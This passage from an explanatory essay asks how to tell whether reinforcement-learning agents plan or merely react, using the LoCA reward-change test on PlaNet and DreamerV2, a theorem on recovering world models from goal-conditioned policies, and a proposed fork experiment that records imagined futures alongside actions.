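The scores need careful interpretation, because Sarsa earned more in the second phase than the two model-based agents that failed. Sarsa kept walking to T1 for the reduced reward of 1, while those agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

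Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, on a simulated two-jointed arm. Both failed because of how they learned their models. When they kept all their past experience, old records of the reward at T1 interfered with the new ones, and the models overestimated that reward. When the researchers cleared the stored experience at the start of each phase, the models predicted the reward at T1 correctly but lost accuracy on the rewards elsewhere.

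Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, fixed both agents with selective forgetting. When the store has enough experiences from one neighbourhood, a new one replaces the oldest from that neighbourhood instead of the oldest overall. A separate network identifies neighbouring states by learning from random exploration which ones are a single action apart. With a large ordinary store, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 after the change. With selective forgetting, it predicted about 1, which was correct, and retained what it had learned about T2.

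PlaNet and DreamerV2 then came close to the best possible performance in the second phase, as did a neural-network version of Dyna, a classic background-planning method. The researchers changed only the reward, and they used environments that were easy to explore. The goal in the basic arm task was about 25 actions away on average, and they expect longer tasks to demand better planning as well.

PlaNet plans when it acts, whereas DreamerV2 plans only in training and then follows its policy. Both failed the test before the repair and passed it afterwards, so the result depended on their stored experience, not on when they planned. The researchers freeze an agent's learning while they measure its performance, so the repaired DreamerV2 was acting on a policy it had already updated. The LoCA papers don't claim that the test identifies the mechanism, and Van Seijen and colleagues say that very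 different internal processes can generate similar behaviour.

### World models recovered from choices

If an agent takes its goal as an input, an experimenter can simply give it a new one. Success at a single new goal shows little about whether the agent plans, since a lookup table with a separate row for each goal could switch just as quickly. *General agents contain world models*, whose theorem came up earlier, examines what follows if an agent succeeds at many goals.

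The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success on each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Unless each new attempt counts as a return to the start, the fork breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, because the agent can't go back.

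The experimenter recovers each transition probability as described earlier, by finding the $k$ at which the agent stops betting on more than $k$ successes in a series of tries. For each try, the agent goes to the state in question, takes the action, observes the result and later returns. In the earlier example, with a true probability of 0.7 and ten tries, a perfect agent switches at 7 because the odds reverse there: "more than 6" has a 65% chance, but "more than 7" has only 38%. The switch comes at the median number of successes. An imperfect agent may change a little early or late, which gives the error bound

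$$\left|\hat{p} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate. With $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.22 if the agent can handle 11 subgoals and 0.07 if it can handle 101. The policy of an agent that succeeds at long goals must therefore contain accurate information about the environment.

The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

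Short-sighted agents, which are good only at goals they must achieve with their next action, are an exception. If one action has a 70% chance of success and another has 40%, such an agent takes the first. It would do the same if the chances were 95% and 5%, so its choice doesn't reveal either number. According to a second theorem, no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from the agent's policy alone.

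According to the paper, its main theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table with the same policy would yield the same model.

Repeating the extraction after a local change would be more informative. Suppose the experimenter blocks a passage and lets the agent discover this only from the cell in front of the passage. A table of stored responses would still give the old answer for most goals whose route uses the passage, while a planner could give new answers for all of them. An agent with an outdated policy may no longer meet the theorem's standard of success, but the paper also gives a version of the theorem for agents that do well according to their own model of the world. The procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

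### Recording the future and the action together

An imagined future may have no effect on an agent's action, and an action may change for reasons unrelated to planning. A combined test would record both. At the fork, it could go as follows:

1. Save a copy of the trained agent. At the fork, record its imagined futures for both turns, with their predicted rewards, and then record which way it turns.
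2. Remove the 10 and let the agent discover this from the last cell. Allow its world model to learn, but switch off replay and any other training of its policy or values.
3. Return the agent to the fork. Record its imagined futures again before it moves, and then its first turn.
4. Restore the saved copy and repeat the test with other changes.

The second step is necessary because of agents like DreamerV2. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues examined its predicted rewards and its behaviour, and both changed as they should after their repair. But the new predictions had changed the policy through training, before the agent acted. In some agents, it may not be possible to separate knowledge of the world from the response to it. In the recurrent network trained on the two-step task, for example, the same activity could hold both.

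The imagined future must also come from inside the agent. An outside simulator uses the policy to choose each action, so the route it predicts changes whenever the policy's choices do, even if the agent only reacts.

There are four possible results:

| Imagined future after the change | First turn | Counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that the reward is gone | Left | Planning |
| Shows that the reward is gone | Right | Reacting |
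| Still shows the reward | Right | Neither |
| Still shows the reward | Left | Neither |

In the second row, the agent has an accurate forecast but doesn't act on it. The table agent would behave like this if someone attached a world model to it. Its belief map would reveal a similar mismatch. After the change, the map for the right turn still shows the route to the last cell, which is now worth nothing, but the stored value is still 7.29.

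The third row fits either a reactive agent or a planner whose world model missed the change. The experimenter can test for the second case by checking the model's prediction in the last cell. In the fourth row, information about the change affected the action by some other route, so the displayed future doesn't explain the turn.

The first row is the strongest result for planning, but it needs further checks. One check is to reduce the reward instead of removing it. A reward of 2 is worth $0.729 \times 2 \approx 1.46$ at the fork, so a planner should lower its forecast and still turn right. A reward of 1 is worth 0.73, so a planner should turn left. An agent that avoids any place where something has changed would turn left both times.

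A successor representation would pass that check, so the experimenter should also block the right branch and leave the 10 in place. If an agent using a successor representation discovers the block only from the cell just before it, the visits it has stored for the fork still include the last cell, so it turns right, whereas a planner turns left. Blocking the branch also makes the imagined future easier to check, because the predicted states should change and not just the reward. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* similarly explains that reversing transitions lets researchers tell predictions of states from predictions of reward in brain activity.

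Even then, the imagined future and the action might change together because both depend on something else. The experimenter can test this by editing the imagined future so that it again shows the reward at the end of an open route. If the agent turns right, the imagined future affects its choice.

When outcomes or choices involve chance, a single first turn is weak evidence. An animal can make a first choice only once, but an experimenter can restore a saved copy of an agent before each of thousands of trials and compare how often it turns left with how often a planner should.
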